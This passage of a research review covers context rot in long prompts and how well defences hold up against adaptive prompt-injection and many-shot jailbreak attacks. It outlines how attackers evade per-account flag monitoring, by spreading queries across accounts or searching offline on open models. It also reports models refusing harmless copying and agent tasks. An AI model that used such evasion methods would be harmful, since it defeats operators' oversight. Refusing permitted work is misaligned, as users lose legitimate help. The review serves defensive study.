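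The table shows how the evolutionary search performed against defences for Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, the simulated office tools described earlier. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. The other four defences are classifiers. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last counts only the attacks that succeeded.

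| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |

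MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, so a developer who tested only that attack would have considered them secure. PIGuard resisted the search best, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The choice of model could matter more than the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search had a 75% success rate with no defence and 47% with spotlighting.

The study's headline result is weaker evidence about gibberish suffixes than it might seem. The study tested ten of the 12 defences against prompt injections and only two, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks. It did not test perplexity filters, SmoothLLM or erase-and-check. The first two have an obvious weakness against the successful attacks, which were readable texts that a filter would rate as probable and that could still work with a few typos. Erase-and-check's certificate is a mathematical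 result, so no attack can refute it, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request instead of adding a suffix.

Nobody seems to have run an equally strong adaptive test of SmoothLLM or of the method that reduces a suffix's influence on the template tokens. Such a test can reveal weaknesses that weaker attacks miss, as when Checkpoint-GCG broke a defence that standard GCG could not.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

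Defenders can argue that a breakable defence is still worthwhile if it stops most attackers or makes them work harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, as they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers as part of a larger defence. But they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

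Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs far more queries to make a suffix than the 20 or fewer that SmoothLLM usually needs to defend against it. But SmoothLLM runs extra queries for every prompt, while an attacker may be able to reuse one suffix on many requests. A service that receives a million prompts a day and runs ten copies of each would run nine million extra queries daily. Low computation is a stronger argument for the classifiers, which need less of it, and for defences that make the attacker repeat the work for each attempt.

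Monitoring across queries can stop crafted suffixes. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had beaten leading developers' deployed classifiers but triggered many flags along the way. Its researchers therefore recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone.

Counting a classifier's flags per account can reveal an automated search for suffixes, even if the classifier is sometimes wrong about single prompts. Suppose an ordinary user triggers the classifier once in 1,000 prompts, and an automated search triggers it on half of its attempts. After 100 prompts, the ordinary user will probably have no flags and the attacker about 50. The operator can then suspend the attacker's account, and the attacker has to start again with a new one.

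UK AISI ran its attack on accounts exempt from such bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. Developing the attack also took months. For a chatbot that strangers use, such delays and bans could keep out a large share of attackers. They are less reassuring for an agent that can transfer money, because a single successful attack may be enough.

An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts to make the pattern harder to find. Monitoring also can't detect a search that runs on the attacker's own copy of an open model, because the service receives only the finished suffix, perhaps in a single query. The attack then fails only if the suffix transfers poorly to the service's model or another defence catches it.

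## Why do models lose accuracy as the prompt gets longer?

A model that answers a question correctly from one page may get it wrong when the prompt also contains five hundred other pages. Researchers have measured this effect, called context rot, many times since 2023. Its causes are much less certain, and each of the usual explanations fits only part of the evidence.

### The middle of the prompt

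In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They used a search system to choose the others, taking the closest matches that lacked the answer so that they looked relevant. They then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

The models did best when the useful passage came at the very beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the useful one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did from memory.

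A larger context window didn't improve accuracy. The versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows scored almost the same on prompts that fitted both.

"Lost in the Middle" also tested models on a task that required exact matching but no comprehension. The models were given a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but several other models struggled with even this, mostly when the pair was in the middle of the list.

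*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long prompts, repeated this kind of test with up to 128,000 tokens and got a different curve. Models generally did best with text near the end of the prompt, and in long prompts they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

### The same question with more text around it

A longer prompt often brings a harder task. A question about thirty contracts may require thirty comparisons, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that length is to blame. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the task fixed and varied only the amount of filler. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. (Chroma works on retrieval, which means finding the relevant text so that a model needn't read everything, so it has a commercial interest in the result.)

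Most of the experiments were needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the researchers hid one sentence, the needle, in a long text and asked the model a question about it. In the usual version, the question and the needle share words. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to it in meaning than others. In short prompts, the better models found even the distant needles. As the prompt grew, accuracy fell faster for distant needles than for close ones. That is a problem in practice because people rarely know a document's wording. An employee may ask a model about time off for a funeral when the staff handbook only mentions compassionate leave.

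The researchers then added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer prompts. Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, which at least told the user that something had gone wrong, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

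All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the filler essays' sentences at random than when they left the essays intact. Chroma has no explanation for this result, which is surprising because a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Accuracy did not vary notably across the 11 needle positions tested, so the U-shaped curve does not appear in every case. But accuracy fell with length in every experiment.

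A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and an extract of the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model scored higher with the extract. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores with both the full history and the extract, but a gap remained.

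Even when models only had to copy a text, such as "apple" repeated many times with the word "apples" somewhere in it, every model copied less accurately as the text grew from 25 to 10,000 words. Claude Opus 4 refused the task 2.89% of the time, once citing concern about reproducing copyrighted text, and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced rows of hyphens. On one 5,000-word text, Qwen3 8B repeatedly wrote that it needed to chill out and might go to the beach.

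The copying task is weaker evidence about long prompts than the needle tests, because the answer grows with the prompt. A model copying 10,000 words has 400 times as many chances to make a mistake as one copying 25 words, and each mistake becomes part of the text it reads as it continues. Chroma also left refusals out of its accuracy scores. But the task does show that a long, harmless prompt can cause a refusal or complete nonsense, and a test that checks only for wrong answers would miss both.

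### When the model can recite the facts

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long prompt lowers accuracy only because it makes the facts harder to find. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, and put filler between the two. The problems came from four tasks: adding up three of 50 listed variables, school maths, multiple-choice questions and writing short computer programs.

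In separate runs, the researchers told the models to copy out the evidence and question word for word, and counted any error as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same number as without filler. Yet its accuracy in answering those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On the variable problems, accuracy fell from 96% to 37% with only 7,500 tokens of filler, while the share of perfect copies fell by just 8 percentage points.

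The researchers then made the filler less and less distracting. First they replaced the essays with blank space. Then they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all, though the positions of the evidence and the question were still 30,000 tokens apart. In another version, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question stayed side by side. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

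| Model and task | Essays | Blanks | Masked filler | Blanks before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variables | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, maths | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, programs | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, variables | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, maths | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
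| Mistral, programs | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The paper's abstract gives losses of 13.9% to 85%, which are percentage points. That range is for essay filler, and the detailed results for essays also include some smaller losses. With blank or masked filler, the losses at this length ranged from 7 to 50 points.

Accuracy fell both when the filler was masked and when the blanks came before the evidence, so length seems to reduce accuracy in at least two ways. The model can't attend to masked filler, so distraction can't explain the first drop, but the distance between the evidence and the question still could. Putting the blanks before the evidence doesn't change that distance, but the model can still attend to 30,000 useless tokens.

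The experiment is less conclusive about retrieval than the title suggests, because the researchers measured copying and problem-solving in separate runs. A model that can copy the evidence when told to may still fail to look it up while solving the problem. Copying was also sometimes imperfect. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, the share of multiple-choice problems that Mistral copied perfectly fell by 28.9 percentage points, more than its accuracy did.

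One example does point to a problem beyond retrieval. The problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model restated all this correctly and worked out that x2 is 100. A few lines later, it concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are small models. The researchers also tried blanks on three larger commercial models, which mostly lost much less accuracy. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 points and gained 6.2 in maths. Claude lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, but the paper's table may contain an error, because it gives identical figures for two of Claude's other tasks. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

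### How much has changed since 2025?

The best models have become far better at finding text in long prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer, reported on his blog that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with prompts of 512,000 to 1 million. The test appears to be a version of MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several very similar requests and the model has to retrieve the response to a particular one. This task is harder than finding a single needle because the other requests act as distractors.

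Other models from 2026 did much worse at a million tokens, according to a blog post by CodingFleet. It gives scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.5, 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini had scored 84.9% on prompts of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, so a newer model isn't always better at this. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide, but if Gemini's drop is accurate, a good score at 200,000 tokens can be a poor predictor of the score at a million.

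Astra's score comes from its developer's own test, which measures whether a model can find text, not whether it can reason with it, so the score doesn't show that context rot is over. The November 2026 study by Belcak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model with a window of 1.05 million tokens, on RULER, a collection of tasks such as finding several needles, tracking variables and picking out common words. With the full text in its prompt, at lengths of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, the model gave only 65.5% of the required answers. On BABILong, which scatters short facts through the text of books and asks the model to combine them, it scored 70.7%.

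Astra may be much better than Sol at such tasks, or its test may just have been easier. Running both models on the same test would show which. The masking experiment is harder to repeat on closed models because it needs access to the model's attention.

### Attention spread over more tokens

One explanation follows from the arithmetic of attention. Because the weights always add up to 1, more tokens leave less for each.

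Suppose that one relevant token has a score 10 higher than each of n other tokens, whose scores are all equal. Its weight is

weight = e^10 ÷ (e^10 + n)

Since e^10 is about 22,000, the relevant token gets most of the attention when n is 1,000 and very little when n is a million. The table also shows the results for an advantage of only 6 and for a distractor that scores just 1 below the relevant token.

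| Other tokens | Advantage of 10 | Advantage of 6 | Advantage of 10, with one distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

A smaller advantage for needles that are distant in meaning from the question would help explain why accuracy falls faster for them. It would explain the effect of distractors less well. In the table, the distractor takes a lot of weight from the relevant token in a short prompt and almost none in a long one, but Chroma found that distractors did more harm in long prompts. Perhaps the model chooses between the two candidates at a later stage, where a weaker signal makes mistakes more likely.

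A model can still pick out a relevant token in a long prompt despite dilution. To keep half of the weight, the token needs an advantage equal to the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. Going from 1,000 to a million therefore only doubles the advantage needed, and a model could learn to produce it in training. Real models also have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and one set may pick out the right token even if the others don't. That would be consistent with Astra's near-perfect score at a million tokens.

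The formula is certain, but its role in context rot is a conjecture. Chroma didn't investigate the mechanism. Dilution could explain the accuracy losses that Du and colleagues found when blanks came before the evidence, but not the losses they found with masked filler, because masked tokens receive no attention weight.

### Distances that training rarely covered

Distance can reduce accuracy because of how a model keeps track of order. The model computes an attention score by comparing a query with a key, and neither contains the token's position unless the developers build it in. Many models, including Llama and Mistral, use rotary encoding, which divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, their positions affect the score only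 through the difference between these angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. The model uses the pairs that turn quickly to detect small distances and the slower ones to detect large distances.

Take a slow pair that turns by 0.01 degrees per token, and suppose that the two arrows match exactly at distance zero. The pair's contribution to the score is then proportional to

cos(0.01° × distance)

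If the longest training text had 8,000 tokens, the angle reached at most 80 degrees during training, and over that range the cosine falls steadily from 1 to 0.17. The model can learn that a lower value means a more distant token. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, the angle is 300 degrees and the cosine is 0.5, the same as at 6,000, so the learned rule makes the token seem much closer than it is.

Developers can avoid angles that did not occur in training by condensing the positions. If they divide every position by four, a distance of 30,000 counts as 7,500 and the angle is 75 degrees, which is within the training range. But this also moves neighbouring tokens closer together and makes their order harder to distinguish, so the model usually needs more training afterwards. The developers of LongChat 13B, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, condensed positions to extend the window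 from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, then trained the model on texts of the new length. For its tests of the Qwen models, Chroma used YaRN, a more refined method of this kind, to extend the window from 32,768 tokens to 131,072.

Liu and colleagues also found direct evidence that exceeding the trained length hurts accuracy. They tested encoder-decoder models, an older design in which one network processes the whole prompt and another writes the answer. These models did about equally well wherever the useful passage was, but the U-shaped curve appeared once prompts were longer than those used in training.

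The masking experiment needs a different explanation, because 30,000 tokens is within the advertised windows of both Llama 3.1 (128,000) and Mistral (32,000). Du and colleagues suggest that imbalanced training can make a model handle some positions worse than others. They take this idea from earlier work and don't test it, but it is plausible because long texts usually make up a small part of training. For example, the developers of MPT-30B trained it on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048, then on 50 billion in sequences of 8,192, so the longer sequences made up less than 5% of the total.

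Even a long training text gives a model little practice at using information from much earlier in the text. The next word in a novel depends mostly on the last few paragraphs and only occasionally on something from chapter two. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models miss information in the middle of a long prompt because training doesn't teach them that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers generated training questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions depended on a single passage of about 128 tokens, and others on two or more passages. Training on these questions made a version of Mistral 7B much better at using information in the middle of the prompt. The training changed the model's weights but not its design, so the design alone can't have caused the problem. The improvement doesn't prove that a lack of practice caused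 it either, since extra practice might help whatever the original cause was.

### Why the beginning and the end stand out

In ordinary text, the most recent words are usually the best guide to the next one, so training rewards attention to them. This can lead a model to favour the end of a prompt. Some designs also build in this preference. For example, MPT-30B uses ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current position.

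It is harder to explain why models use information from the beginning of a prompt better than information from the middle. One conjecture is that this happens because tokens can't attend to later ones. Every token after the first sentence can take in information from it, but only about half of the prompt's tokens can take in information from a sentence in the middle. More vectors would therefore contain information from the beginning by the time the model answers.

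Another possible reason is that chat training puts the important instructions first. Liu and colleagues also found the U-shaped curve in models without this training, so it can't be the whole explanation. The conjecture about earlier tokens applies to nearly all chatbots, yet *HELMET* and Chroma didn't find an advantage for the beginning in their needle tests. Training can apparently override any bias toward the beginning that a model's design creates.

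### Getting the facts into a short prompt

If length itself lowers accuracy, a model should do better after copying the relevant facts into a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this by asking the model to recite the relevant passages, then giving it only those passages and the question in a fresh prompt.

This method raised GPT-4o's score on one of RULER's question-answering tasks from 68.4% to 72.4% with texts of 32,000 tokens, the largest gain in the test. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.2 points on that task and zero on an easier one. The method also raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on maths problems with 26,250 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. But it added 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove, so some of the benefit comes from reciting the problem, not from shortening the prompt. The method depends on accurate recitation, and when small open models recited the wrong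 passages from RULER's texts, they did worse than without it.

A simpler technique is to put the question both before and after the documents. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the question can influence how the model processes the documents only if it comes before them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, repeating the question this way made models nearly perfect at matching random identifiers but hardly changed their results with Wikipedia passages.

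Leaving out less relevant documents may reduce accuracy only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 1.5% more questions correctly with 50 search results than with 20, and Claude 1.3 answered about 1% more.

Belcak and colleagues stored each document as a file instead of putting it in the prompt. They gave the model simple commands to search for keywords and read a few thousand characters around each match. This search agent's prompt never exceeded 16,000 tokens in the runs below. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for RULER, where they are the share of required answers found.

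| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective reading | Claude Opus 4.5, full text | Claude Opus 4.5, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 65.5 | 96.4 | 62.5 | 95.7 |
| BABILong | 70.7 | 94.0 | 67.1 | 92.0 |
| AA-LCR | 82.0 | 83.0 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

RULER and BABILong, where the gains were large, are artificial tests that place a few relevant sentences in a large amount of irrelevant text. On AA-LCR and LongBench v2, which ask about documents such as company reports and legal texts, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one or two points. Opus 4.5 gained 19 points on AA-LCR, whose document sets average about 100,000 tokens and should mostly fit in the model's 200,000-token window. The RULER baseline for Opus 4.5 is less reliable because every text in that test was longer than the window, which may have caused some of the failures.

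The comparison also changes more than prompt length, because the agent can take many steps and use a command line. Some of RULER's tasks require finding the most frequent words in a text, which a short command can count exactly, so part of the gain may come from better tools.

An agent that reads selectively can miss relevant passages. For example, if it searches for "funeral", it may never open the page on compassionate leave. The agents in this study also searched for synonyms, which reduces the risk, but an answer that overlooks a relevant passage can look as confident as a correct one.

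### Searches that end too early

An agent that searches the web builds up a long prompt as it works. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such searches end. They ran four open models on three collections of difficult questions and had another model classify the results. That model agreed with human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases.

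As the searches got longer, the agent most often ended them by giving up or by giving a wrong answer while expressing doubts in its reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a collection of questions that require persistent searching, 53.4% of searches by the model Qwen3.5 ended in one of these two ways.

Models take longer on hard questions and fail them more often, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length caused the failures. But even when a model failed a question that it got right in at least 80% of its attempts, it often gave up or ended in doubt. Among GLM-4.7 searches of similar length, those with more dead ends were generally more likely to end this way. The prompt's content therefore seems to matter as well as its length, because a record of failed attempts makes another failure more likely. Telling the agent to keep searching hardly helped.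 For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, it lowered the rate of these endings from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Removing old material from the prompt worked better. The table shows four of the seven methods tested. An agent can replace its history with a summary (compaction), keep only the results of its latest three steps, or do both. It can also give parts of the job to sub-agents, which do their own searching and return only a summary. The figures are average accuracy in percent on the three collections.

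| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summary when the history reaches a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Latest results only | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Latest results plus summaries | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Sub-agents | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Of the seven methods, sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 and worst for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent, since the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask the sub-agents for.

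The gains also reflect more tool use. With sub-agents, Qwen3.5 averaged 57.4 searches and other tool calls per BrowseComp question, up from 21.7. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 54.0%. The share of attempts that ended in giving up or in a doubtful wrong answer fell from 53.4% to 6.4%, but the share that ended with no answer rose from zero to 30.4%. A shorter prompt kept the agent searching, but many of the longer attempts ran out of turns before finding anything.

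A fairer comparison also lets the agent with the full history do extra work. When the researchers ran it eight times on each question and took the most common answer, Qwen3.5 reached 64.9%, the same as a single run with sub-agents. Ignoring runs in which the agent gave up or ended in doubt raised this to 69.4%. Across both models and three ways of choosing the final answer, ignoring those runs added 2.6 to 4.9 points. When both approaches were allowed the same number of tool calls, the best method for shortening the prompt beat repeated runs on the two collections where agents gave up most often, but repeated runs did as well or better on the third.

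## Do long prompts weaken refusals and other instructions?

A long prompt can also change which requests a model refuses. It may contain so many examples of an assistant breaking a rule that the model copies them, or it may scatter a harmful request in pieces that each look harmless. Sometimes a model refuses less often only because it handles long prompts poorly, in which case it can't carry out the harmful task either.

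### Learning from bad examples

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that needs a large context window. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. The model still refuses the request after a handful of these examples, but often complies after a few hundred.

The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, the model will translate that word without being told to.

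*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues behind the announcement, covered five models of the time. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers. On requests for malicious content, success was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. Examples from one narrow topic did not make models comply with requests on another, but a varied mixture of examples did.

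The researchers also tried adding a GCG suffix to the examples. The suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful answer when there were no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. They suspect it works only near the position where the search optimised it.

### What the power law means for a defence

Anil and colleagues measured the attack's strength with the same kind of loss that GCG uses, the negative logarithm of the probability of a particular harmful answer. On average, this loss fell with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

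average loss = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets how high the loss starts, α sets how quickly more examples lower it, and K is the value it never goes below.

Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.3 and K is 0. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples then halves the loss, from 8 with one example to 4 with 10, 2 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 1 to about 37%.

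When K is 0, the law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's intercept and α determines its slope. The table compares two hypothetical defences, one that doubles C and one that halves α.

| Defence | Loss, 10 examples | Loss, 100 examples | Loss, 1,000 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | about 1,000 |
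| C doubled | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | about 10,000 |
| α halved | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | about 1 million |

With 10 examples, doubling C looks like a better defence than halving α. The two are equal with 100 examples, and halving α gives far more protection against longer attacks, so a developer who tested only short attacks would choose the wrong defence.

A higher intercept may still be enough in practice. At 100 tokens each, 10,000 examples would fill a million-token window. Anil and colleagues accept that this could protect a model with a limited window, but they found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again. A slope near zero or a high floor would protect the model at any prompt length. If the floor, K, were 4.6, the probability would typically stay below 1% however many examples the attacker added.

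Ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left the slope unchanged. The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. This training also raised only the intercept, and Anthropic wrote that it "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

Larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the attack uses the same ability that lets a model learn from legitimate examples. A defence that removed this ability would make the model less useful.

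### A flatter slope after all

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope for Llama 3.1 8B. (Panickssery had also worked on the earlier study.) They combined training with input sanitisation, which removes the chat template's role markers from the user's text, so an attacker has to invent other labels for the fake user and assistant. The roughly 4,000 training examples included attacks with invented labels, attacks with the real markers, and ordinary conversations. The researchers think the invented labels explain why their training generalised and the earlier training did not.

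The figures below are the percentages of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate when the attacker could use the real markers. The longest attack had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions.

| Test | Original model, 4 examples | Original model, longest attack | Trained model, longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 96 | 56 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 94 | 71 | 99 |
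| Harmful questions, set 3 | 97 | 79 | 96 |
| Ordinary questions, after examples of insulting answers | 58 | 4 | 100 |

The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned from harmless examples just as well. But in direct comparisons on ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's answers.

The tests may have stopped too early. On the first set of harmful questions, the loss still fell with more examples, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000. If their estimate is right, the defence could fail well within the window.

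### A reminder near the end

An operator who can't retrain a model can try to block the attack by changing the prompt. With 205 examples, the attack in the 2024 study succeeded on 61% of requests for deceptive content. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, but adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings affect the model's usefulness, for example by making it refuse harmless requests.

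In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose adding one example of a refusal after the user's request, and report that this substantially reduces attack success on open and commercial models. They based the method on activations recorded in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of a harmful request that followed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. With one example, the activation lay among those for harmful requests. It moved steadily away as the number of examples grew, and with 16 it lay among those for harmless requests.

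The paper suggests that each example acts like a small, temporary step of harmful training, and that the refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction. The drift was measured, but this explanation for it has gaps. The formula averages the steps instead of adding them, so it doesn't by itself explain why sixteen similar examples should move the activation further than two. The explanation also assumes that the refusal corrects the activation at the request, which can't happen in these models because the refusal comes after the request and a token can't attend to later ones. The refusal can only influence the tokens that follow it, including the answer, though that may be enough for the defence to work.

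### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so the power law alone doesn't show whether the examples or the length weakens the model's refusals. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that models refused when no other text preceded the request.

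When 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples filled the same length, the attack's success depended more on the length than on the number of examples. Harmless examples weakened the Llama models at least as much as harmful ones. Repeating a single harmless example also worked, as did meaningless placeholder text.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, behaved more predictably. It complied more often after harmful examples, and harmless ones had little effect. Later training made the model more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta, its developer, had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Perhaps the model learned to keep refusing after a long series of harmful answers but not after a long series of anything else.

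These results don't show that length alone unlocks a model. In the comparisons above, the prompt also contained an instruction that pushed the model towards compliance. With a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted. Success also didn't rise steadily with length, as a power law would suggest. It typically reached a first peak at only 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The first peak can hardly be an effect of very long prompts. (The two studies also measured different things. Anil and colleagues fitted their law to the probability of particular answers, while Kim and colleagues counted the answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.)

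In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant filler raised attack success on Llama 3.1 8B much less than text related to the harmful request did.

The content of a long prompt therefore matters, but it doesn't have to be harmful to weaken refusals. This limits what a prompt filter can catch. A classifier that looks for long runs of harmful answers could catch the 2024 attack, but in a prompt full of harmless questions and answers, it could flag only the final request.

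### Fewer refusals, but also less ability

An agent's prompt can grow long without any attacker. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks that use simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which gave detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, or less if a model couldn't take that much. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

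| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the end of its window | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high | stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

The paper gives two different results for Grok 4 Fast. According to the abstract, its refusal rate fell to about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, but the results section describes a fall by about half. The rate fell in both accounts, whereas GPT-4.1-nano's rose.

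GPT-4.1-nano has a context window of one million tokens and Grok 4 Fast has a window of two million, but both had degraded severely by about 100,000 tokens. Most of Grok's drop came between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model does more harm. The amount of harm depends on two rates:

share of harmful tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate) × share completed when the model doesn't refuse

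Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and completes 18 of the other 20. With a long prompt, it refuses only 40 but can't complete any of the other 60. Its refusal rate has halved, but the number of harmful tasks it completes has fallen from 18 to zero. Grok 4 Fast came close to this pattern, since it could no longer do even the harmless tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case, although its results changed less. With up to 50,000 tokens of filler, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on the harmful tasks, while keeping most of its ability.

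A higher refusal rate can be misleading too. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long prompts, and Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks. Filters run by the hosting companies may also have contributed. In a small share of cases, the agent refused only after using a tool. A late refusal is a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may already have sent a message or changed a file.

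### Requests that the model has to piece together

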